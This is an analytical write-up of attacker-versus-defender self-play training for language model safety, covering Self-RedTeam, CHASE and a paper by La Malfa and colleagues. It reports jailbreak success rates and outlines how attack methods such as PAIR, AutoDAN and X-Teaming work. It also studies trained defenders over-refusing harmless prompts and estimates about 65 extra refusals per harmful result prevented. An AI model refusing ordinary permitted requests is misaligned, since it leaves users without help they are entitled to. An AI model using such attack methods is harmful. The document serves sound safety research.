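| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Lookalike compliance | AlpacaEval win rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.91% | 80.4% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.73% | 79.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.51% | 68.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 20.99% | 69.1% |
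| Fixed attacks and fine-tuning | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.50% | 74.6% |
| Self-play and fine-tuning (Self-RedTeam) | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.09% | 74.3% |

Self-play cut the AlpacaEval win rate from 36.91% to 20.99%, although the model still answered more than 95% of the lookalikes and 97.1% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Its answers had become worse, but it wasn't refusing much more often.

The new format, in which the model writes its reasoning and its answer in separate marked parts, seems a more likely cause of the lower win rate than self-play itself. Training on fixed attacks reduced the win rate almost as much as self-play with hidden reasoning, while self-play without hidden reasoning did not reduce it. Training rewarded the model for using the format and for giving harmless answers in it, but not for giving good ones.

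The remedy was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. Liu and colleagues built 30,000 examples from harmless prompts. The original model answered each prompt and then, in a new session, wrote reasoning that could have led to that answer. After filtering out harmful answers and wrong refusals, they trained the model on these examples alongside the game, so that it practised giving its earlier answers in the new format.

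This brought the AlpacaEval win rate back to 38.09%, but attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 27.2% to 37.2%, and the IFEval score recovered only about half of what it had lost. For the 14B model, self-play without hidden reasoning looks like a serious alternative. It had lower attack success than the final method and nearly the same win rate, though its compliance with the lookalikes was about two points lower.

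Fine-tuning also restored the win rate of the 3B and 7B Qwen models. Llama's win rate fell from 24.74% to 17.68% after self-play and recovered only partly, to 21.41%, with fine-tuning. These scores also vary between runs. For example, two evaluations of self-play on the 7B model gave 20.73% and 14.93%.

Multiple-choice tests would not have revealed the damage, because choosing the right option is a different skill from writing a helpful reply. The 14B model scored 78.9% on MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, both before and after self-play.

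La Malfa and colleagues did find a loss on tests with one right answer. Self-RedTeam's 3B model averaged 67.1% over five tests of reasoning, mathematics and reading, compared with 74.5% for the original model and 73.8% for La Malfa and colleagues' own model. On one of the five, a set of science questions, Self-RedTeam's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.8%. Liu and colleagues tested the same model on questions from the same set and found almost no change, from 45.7% to 45.0%. La Malfa and colleagues required the models to put their answers inside marked tags, which may have exposed a weakness in following the format. At 14B, Self-RedTeam's average score did not fall.

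A model can over-refuse and still get a good AlpacaEval score. After latent adversarial training, Qwen2.5-7B refused almost half of XSTest's harmless prompts, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell only from 35.04% to 32.22%. AlpacaEval's instructions rarely look dangerous, so they seldom trigger refusals.

### Freezing the original model doesn't guarantee helpfulness

*CHASE* (2026), another method that trains an attacker and a defender against each other, leaves harmless prompts out of the defender's training. On a harmful prompt, the defender receives a reward of 0 for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing, with a bonus for explaining the refusal well and suggesting a safe alternative. The paper argues that the original model already answers harmless prompts well, with a reward of about 0.8, so training on them would teach it almost nothing. It also argues that the model's helpfulness stays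 in the frozen parameters while an adapter learns to refuse.

The argument holds at the start of training, when every response to a harmless prompt earns about the same reward. But the adapter is active on harmless prompts too, so learning to refuse attacks can change the model's answers to them. Suppose the defender starts refusing harmless requests a quarter of the time, and a refusal earns 0 instead of 0.8. A typical group of four responses would then contain one refusal and average 0.6, so training would push the model away from refusing, a correction that training without harmless prompts would not provide.

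Adapters on frozen models can make over-refusal worse. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues froze the original models and included harmless conversations in training, but the trained defenders still refused more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts than the original models had (6.7% for Qwen and 10.6% for Gemma).

The measured rate of refusing harmless prompts depended heavily on the test prompts. On held-out harmless prompts like those in its training, Qwen's trained defender refused only about one in 300. In the evaluation based on AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests, its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.9% to 7.6%. A developer who tested only on prompts like those used in training would have missed this increase.

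The trained defender's refusal rate also has to be compared with the original model's to see how much training changed it. In the AdvBench evaluation, DeepSeek's trained defender refused 22.0% of harmless prompts, but the original model had already refused 21.7%. On the held-out prompts, its refusal rate rose from 0% to 5%.

A small increase in refusals can outweigh a larger fall in attack success, because most users ask for harmless things. Imagine 1,000 conversations like those in the WildJailbreak test, of which 10 have a harmful goal. Training lowered Qwen's attack success by 8.1 points and raised its refusals by 5.3 points:

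$$10 \times 0.081 \approx 0.8 \text{ harmful results prevented}, \qquad 990 \times 0.053 \approx 52 \text{ extra refusals}.$$

This is about 65 extra refusals for each harmful result prevented. Most real requests look less suspicious than these, so the actual number would probably be lower. Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile also depends on how serious the prevented harm is. A developer can't judge this from two percentages alone, and also needs an estimate of how common harmful requests are.

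### Some requests are harmless only in context

Over-refusal can also come from missing information. Suppose somebody asks how to reset a router's password. In one conversation they have been setting up their own home network, and in another they have been working out how to spy on a neighbour. If the defender sees only the latest message, it must treat both requests alike.

La Malfa and colleagues prove a version of this in *Reflections and Fragments*. They consider a message that is useful to answer in a harmless conversation but completes a harmful plan in another. A defender given only the current message can't both prevent every harmful outcome and help in the harmless conversation. Giving it a fixed number of recent messages doesn't solve the problem in general, because the message that reveals the harmful plan may have come earlier.

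The proposed solution is a "watchman", a record that is updated after each message and tracks whether it is still safe to answer. If the record is perfect and some further assumptions hold, a defender can be completely safe and still help. An imperfect record can make two kinds of error, which have separate effects. If it misses at most 1% of dangerous moments, a three-turn conversation goes wrong at most 3% of the time. If it wrongly flags at most 5% of the moments when an answer would help, the defender keeps at least 95% of the helpfulness it would have with a perfect record, provided that helpfulness adds up from turn to turn.

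The test set for a multi-turn defender therefore needs harmless conversations as well as harmless single prompts. The most informative conversations would end with the same message as a harmful one and differ only in the earlier messages. A defender that refuses the final message in both conversations has no advantage over one without memory.

### Attackers that were not part of training

A defender's record against its own attacker is weak evidence of how it will do against others, so Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam's defender against three automated attack methods it had not trained against. PAIR uses a language model to revise a jailbreak after each reply. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks by selecting, combining and altering the most successful ones. X-Teaming spreads an attack over several messages, which GPT-4o plans and another model writes. The table shows attack success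 before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Attack | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 29.7% → 14.8% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 21.8% → 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 51.8% → 45.2% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 17.0% → 10.5% |
| X-Teaming | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |

The defender improved in all nine cases. These tests used different judges from the one that supplied its training rewards, so it is less likely that the model had only learned to score well with its training judge. But X-Teaming still succeeded most of the time. It used 50 harmful goals with ten plans for each, so the fall in its success rate at 7B means that it succeeded on four fewer goals.

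An always-refuse model would score 0% in every cell, so usefulness must be tested too. A fixed set of harmless prompts gives only an average, which can hide refusals on a narrow topic. For example, a defender that answers 97% of the lookalikes might still refuse every question about a particular medicine.

A developer could look for such gaps by freezing the trained defender and training a new attacker to write harmless requests, rewarding it whenever the defender refuses one. The highest refusal rate the attacker achieves would be an estimate of the defender's worst-case helpfulness, which La Malfa and colleagues propose to maximise among defenders that never allow a harmful outcome. The attacker might miss the worst case. It would also find prompts that the judge wrongly labels harmless, so people would need to check a sample before counting those refusals as mistakes.
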